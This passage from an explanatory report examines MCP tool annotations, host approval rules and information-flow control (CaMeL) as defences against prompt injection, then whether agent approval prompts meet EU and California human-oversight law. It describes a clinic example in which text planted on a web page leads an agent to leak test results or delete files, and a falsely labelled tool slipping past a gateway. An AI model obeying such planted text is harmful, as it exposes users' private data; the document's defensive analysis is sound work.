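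If the server labels the result instead, it can choose the label after it has the data and knows who wrote it. SEP-1913 allows a separate label for each item, so `read_email` could return ten emails and mark only the three from unknown senders as open-world. The host would have to read these labels before passing the emails to the model. It would also need rules for judging senders, since a colleague's email may quote a stranger's.

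### Labels for each call

SEP-1862 addresses tools such as `run_sql`, whose risk depends on their arguments. Its own example is `manage_files`, which can read or delete files. Under the proposal, the client can first send the intended arguments in a separate request:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "manage_files",
    "arguments": { "action": "read" }
  }
}
```

The server returns the tool's definition with labels for this particular call, here `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false`, so the host can skip the prompt. If the server doesn't support such requests, the host uses the fixed label, which describes the worst case. The server returns the whole definition so that later versions could add other details, such as the price of a call, without a separate request for each.

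Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the idea but asked what a client should do if the returned definition no longer accepts the arguments the client just sent. A host would also have to make sure that it runs the call with the same arguments it checked.

Privacy is a bigger problem. The arguments of `send_message` include the message, so a host that resolves the call before asking the user has already given the text to the server. If the server is malicious, it still has the test results even if the user refuses the call. Hosts could safely resolve calls to servers they trust with the data, but for other servers they should ask the user first or rely on the fixed label.

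### How a host could tighten approval

A **tainted session** is one in which the model has read content that an attacker may have written. The host has to track this itself. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the July 2026 revision removed sessions, and a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. A server therefore can't use the list to warn one user that their conversation has become risky.

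For each conversation, the host could record whether the model has read untrusted content and whether it has read private data. It would then ask the user before a call if

tainted AND private data read AND the call can send data out

In the clinic example, the rule would work like this:

| Call | Host's response | What the host has recorded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page`, the clinic's website | Runs it | Tainted |
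| `read_email`, "appointment" | Runs it | Tainted, private data read |
| `send_message`, to the sister | Asks | No change |
| `read_email`, "test results" | Runs it | No change |
| `send_message`, to an unknown number | Asks | No change |
| `fetch_page`, with the results in the address | Asks | No change |

The approval prompt for the message to the unknown number would show that number and a text full of test results, so the user would have a good chance of stopping the leak. If the user refuses, the model might try the last call. The new rule makes the most difference for that call, because a host that exempts every read-only tool from approval would run it without asking the user.

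The rule also interrupts the message to the sister, even though the user asked for it. Since the host never clears its record during a conversation, it will ask for approval of every later call that can send data out. If a long conversation includes 100 such calls and the rule takes effect after the tenth, the user will see 90 prompts, and the experiments on approval fatigue suggest that the user will become less attentive. A host could exempt recipients the user has named, or suggest starting a new conversation for an unrelated task.

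Planted text can also make the model delete the user's files. This requires no private data or outside connection, so preventing data theft isn't enough. A host should also tighten approval for destructive calls as soon as the session is tainted.

### Five questions for a new label

In their March post, the maintainers propose five questions for judging a new annotation. The table applies them to SEP-1913 and to `reversibleHint`, which would indicate to a host whether the user can undo a tool's effects.

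| Question | SEP-1913 | `reversibleHint` |
|---|---|---|
| What would a client do differently? | Ask before private data leaves a tainted session | Skip the prompt, or add a stronger warning |
| Does the label need trust? | Not when it adds a check, but its absence can't prove that data is safe | Yes when true, no when false |
| Would `_meta` be enough? | Only if one company runs the host and all the servers | Often, for a company's own tools |
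| Does it help with combinations? | Yes, this is its main purpose | Only a little |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint if unlabelled results count as untrusted, otherwise a contract | A hint if it changes the wording, a contract if it removes the prompt |

Here, a "contract" is a label that is useful only if it is true. The maintainers would rather replace such labels with enforcement. For a local file tool, the host could keep its own backup instead of relying on the server's label to know that a deletion is reversible. It can't do that for a customer database run by another company, where `reversibleHint` would be more useful but harder to verify.

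SEP-1913 does better on these questions because a host can use it mainly to add checks. Its value still depends on how the host treats unlabelled data. If the host treats an unlabelled email as safe, an attacker benefits whenever a server omits the label. Treating the email as untrusted taints sessions almost immediately until most servers adopt the labels.

### Do more unverified labels add security?

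The critics object that more labels only let a server make more promises. This objection is strong against any label that removes a check. It is weaker for the clinic attack, because the attacker wrote a comment on a web page and doesn't control any of the servers. An honest mail server has no reason to hide that a message came from a stranger, and the host can use that information without being able to verify it.

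In practice, even honest servers may not send the labels. Most servers in Afsar's random sample of local packages had no annotations, and judging who wrote each item in a result takes more work than setting four fixed values.

MCPProxy, a gateway that Dumbris describes, uses the existing hints to sort tools into read, write and destructive classes, and gives each agent a token for the classes it may use. If a prompt injection hijacks a reporting agent that has only a read token, the gateway will block a call to a correctly labelled `delete_record`. But it will allow the call if the tool is falsely labelled read-only, because the gateway checks the label, not what the tool does.

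The gateway's design also has a mistake that richer labels might prevent. To detect the lethal trifecta, Dumbris proposes treating tools that aren't read-only as the ones with access to private data, which would miss read-only tools such as `read_email`. None of the four hints would identify tools with that access any better. Richer labels wouldn't prevent another mistake, which is that the gateway classes unlabelled tools as "write" although the schema's defaults make them destructive.

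### Controlling where data can go

**Information-flow control** relies less on the model's behaviour. Software outside the model records where each piece of data came from and checks rules before the data goes anywhere. The 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies this idea to AI agents in a system called CaMeL.

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second extracts facts from web pages and emails but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from and who may receive it.

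In the clinic example, the first model would plan to fetch the page, find the appointment and text the sister. The attacker's comment would reach only the second model, which can't add another message to the plan. The second model could still return a false value, such as the wrong text for the appointment, so the interpreter also checks each value before a tool uses it. A rule might let mailbox data go only to people the user named.

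The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. "Provable" means that the interpreter enforces its rules whatever the models produce, but the rules themselves may be wrong. CaMeL also doesn't stop the assistant from repeating false information to the user, such as the wrong opening hours from a web page.

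Unlike the session-wide rule above, CaMeL tracks individual values, so one suspicious page doesn't make every later message suspect. But someone still has to specify that the mailbox is private and that the clinic's page may contain a stranger's text. Honest servers could supply some of that information through SEP-1913's labels, and a company could classify its most sensitive sources by hand.

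## Can a confirmation prompt satisfy a legal duty of human oversight?

EU law requires that people be able to oversee some AI systems, including many that screen job applicants. Information-flow control can keep an applicant's CV from leaking, but it doesn't give anyone a say in who is hired. An employer might hope that its agent's approval prompts are enough to meet the oversight requirement.

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for one job and connects an agent to the MCP server for its recruitment database. The agent reads each application with `read_application`, compares it with the job description and picks 280 to reject. For each one, it calls `reject_applicant`, which closes the application and emails the applicant. Before each call, the host shows a recruiter the tool's name and an applicant number, such as 8812, with buttons to allow or refuse the call.

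### What the AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its human oversight duties for **high-risk** systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed field qualifies. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, classification depends on a system's purpose and on how an organisation actually uses it, so a chatbot that answers employees' general questions differs from a system that ranks applicants. The screening agent is very likely high-risk, but these duties don't cover an assistant that tidies a Downloads folder, because it isn't high-risk.

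They don't cover the screening agent yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). EU lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and national preparations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026, recitals).

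Article 14 concerns a system's design. The **provider**, which develops the system and markets it or uses it under its own name, must make effective oversight possible. It can build controls into the system or specify measures for the **deployer**, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

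| Article 14(4) | What the prompt gives the recruiter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | One call at a time | Training, known failure cases, a view of all 300 applicants |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output | Nothing | Training, and checks on whether the recruiter still disagrees when they should |
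| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A tool name and a number | The application, the job criteria and the agent's reasons |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A chance to refuse this rejection | A way to reverse earlier rejections or question the shortlist |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A refusal of one call | A control that ends the whole run cleanly |

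The prompt meets (d) best, because a refusal keeps applicant 8812 in the running. But the recruiter sees only the people the agent proposes to reject, and no prompt appears if the agent wrongly shortlists someone.

The prompt also comes late, because the agent has done all the judging before the recruiter sees a number. A host may let a read-only tool such as `read_application` run without asking for approval, and the agent then compares applicants in the model's text, without any tool call that could trigger a prompt.

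Some failures are visible only across the whole series of rejections. If the agent rejects 135 of the 150 men who applied and 145 of the 150 women, each rejection might look reasonable by itself, but 15 of the 20 people left are men. A recruiter who answers 280 separate prompts has no good way to notice that, while one page with the totals would show it immediately.

The recruiter would finish in about an hour and a quarter if each decision took 16.3 seconds, the median for a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Reading each rejected application for five minutes would take more than 23 hours.

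Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The only confirmation it spells out is for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. For other systems, the oversight measures must fit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The employer would probably get better oversight by dropping the 280 prompts and having a recruiter review the shortlist, the totals and a sample of rejected applications before any email goes out.

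### What the employer has to add

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. It must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. A confirmation prompt can't make a recruiter competent or give them the authority to overrule a hiring manager. IAPP adds that an organisational chart, which companies tend to point to as proof of oversight, isn't enough.

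Approval prompts can help with the logs if the host saves the answers. The database server's log would list 280 rejections without showing who approved them, so the employer needs the host's records too.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a more practical idea of what good oversight involves. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for those institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Its measures include:

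- a maximum workload for each reviewer's shift, and no other tasks during reviews;
- a second, independent reviewer for decisions with legal or other serious effects;
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- a record and analysis of every override;
- planted errors, to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond;
- regular audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10%.

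A host could support several of these by counting prompts per shift or recording response times, but the employer still has to do most of the work. The EDPS also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, its design is deficient and nobody should put it into production until the design is fixed. An employer therefore can't excuse an unreliable screening agent by saying the recruiter will catch its mistakes.

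### When does a click count as a human decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the screening agent. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. These exceptions come with safeguards, such as a right to human review in the contract and consent cases. The employer needs an exception unless the recruiter's click makes the rejection a human decision.

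Regulators have long held that not every click counts as human oversight. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, says the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's later guidance goes further and requires reviewers to weigh relevant factors beyond the ones the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

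Applicant 8812's rejection would probably fail these tests. The recruiter may have full authority to refuse the call, but a number isn't "all the relevant data". Even if the prompt also included the agent's summary of the application, the recruiter would still be relying on facts the agent selected.

Courts have also examined whether the person who formally makes a decision actually decides. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* calls this a broad interpretation of Article 22. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking could itself be an automated decision if the recruiter nearly always follows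 it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic.

Routine approval can therefore leave a decision "solely automated", as the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, pointed out in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the recruiter assessed the output, so the employer needs other evidence that they did.

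The UK has since put "meaningful human involvement" into statute. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes a person's involvement before a decision from a review requested afterwards. An approval prompt could count as involvement, but an appeal form can't, because the company has already made the decision. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the ICO engaged with over 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective oversight.

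A more attentive reviewer doesn't guarantee a better result either. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French regulator CNIL, warns that human intervention can make outcomes worse, because some people accept a system's suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

### A law that does specify the confirmation

EU payment law is much more exact about what a person must see and what their approval covers. Since 2019, **dynamic linking** has applied to most remote electronic payments, such as online purchases. It works in four steps:

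1. The bank or payment company makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The payer authenticates with two independent factors, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint.
3. This generates a code that is specific to that amount and that payee.
4. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid.

For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the named payees. Because asking every time would be burdensome, the rules exempt some payments from this step, including many of up to €30. To limit fraud, the payment company must ask again once exempt payments reach €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit it uses.

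| | Dynamic linking | Typical approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Amount and payee | The tool's name and, in many hosts, its inputs |
| How they answer | Two independent factors | A click |
| What the approval covers | That amount and payee | One call, or every later call to the tool |
| What happens if the details change | The approval fails | It depends on the host |
| Who checks the approval | The payment company | Only the host |

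"Allow for this session" is furthest from the legal model because it covers any later amount and payee. The signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Weng's hash of the approved action come closer to it. An agent's approval prompt doesn't replace dynamic linking, because the payment company would still have to apply its own check.

The employer could borrow this idea for `reject_applicant`. A linked approval would show that the recruiter agreed to reject applicant 8812 and that nobody swapped in 8821 afterwards, but not that the recruiter had read the application. A narrow confirmation is enough in payment law because payers are spending their own money and usually know what they meant to buy. The recruiter is deciding about someone else and has to look up the facts.

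### California's rule on firing

A California law signed on 30 September 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires more than approval. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

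National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds they were on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. If an agent's confirmation prompt showed only `terminate_employee` and a staff number, the reviewer would have nothing to check.

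TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the reviewer must provide their own evidence, but the statute requires less. It lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, so they could recheck the timecards and confirm the absences without learning about the leave.

The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. In a case over the human review rules, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. A record of what the reviewer checked would help it do so. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though the law also allows other remedies. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that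 the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to.

SB 947 doesn't cover the rejected applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have included hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). California's privacy regulations do apply to hiring decisions at the larger businesses they cover. Their test for human involvement, which is close to the European one, requires a person who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

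Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Who has to comply?

A software company that sells the agent as a tool for screening applicants is the provider under the AI Act and has to design it for human oversight. The employer that uses it is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the employer normally answers to applicants for the decision because it decides why and how to use their data. SB 947 also puts its duties on employers.

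The maker of a general-purpose host, such as a desktop assistant, doesn't take on the duties of a high-risk provider just because someone could use it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an employer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become the provider itself. If a recruiter connects a general assistant to the applicant database, the employer could therefore have the duties of both provider and deployer.

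Server authors have the lightest duties. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools built into it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. If a volunteer publishes a recruitment server and wrongly labels `reject_applicant` as read-only, the label doesn't excuse the provider or the employer from ensuring proper oversight.

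A MUST in the specification isn't law, and no regulator enforces it. A host can follow every MUST without meeting Article 14, and a system without approval prompts could meet it by other means. Official European standards have more legal weight, since a provider that follows one is generally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but the standards for high-risk systems are late. Articles 14 and 26 and the EDPS checklist don't mention agents or tool calls. Article 14's reference to a system's "level of autonomy" comes closest, and it implies that an agent that acts on its own needs stronger oversight than a program that only suggests a ranking.

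### Evidence of oversight, or someone to blame?

Approval prompts and elicitations can still help a company prove it complied. They give a person a chance to stop the action, and a host can record who answered, when, and what they saw. A server could go further by providing an approval page on its own site that shows the application and the agent's reasons, and requires the recruiter to enter their own reasons.

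The value of this evidence depends on how compliance is tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The screening agent would pass a checklist that requires only that a person can refuse each rejection. In an experiment, an auditor might plant ten well-qualified applicants among the rejections and count how many of those ten rejections the recruiter overturns. If the recruiter overturns none, the record of prompts is evidence that oversight failed.

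Critics worry that the record will mainly protect the company. It would show that a named recruiter allowed 280 rejections, but not that the recruiter had 16 seconds for each and no access to the applications. *Better together* identifies accountability as one argument for human oversight, since a person can be legally liable and an AI system can't. Holding the person liable seems fair only if they had a real chance to decide differently. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness alone won't give a recruiter more time to review each rejection.

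The laws described here don't let an employer pass its duty to the recruiter who clicked. The EDPS checklist likewise says failures should lead to a review of the whole system, "not scapegoating". Private users have less protection from blame. The AI Act doesn't treat someone who uses an assistant for personal purposes as a deployer, so they have no oversight duty. If the assistant deletes their files after they click "allow", the dispute will probably depend on consumer law and the host's terms of service, and the host's maker may cite the click in its defence.
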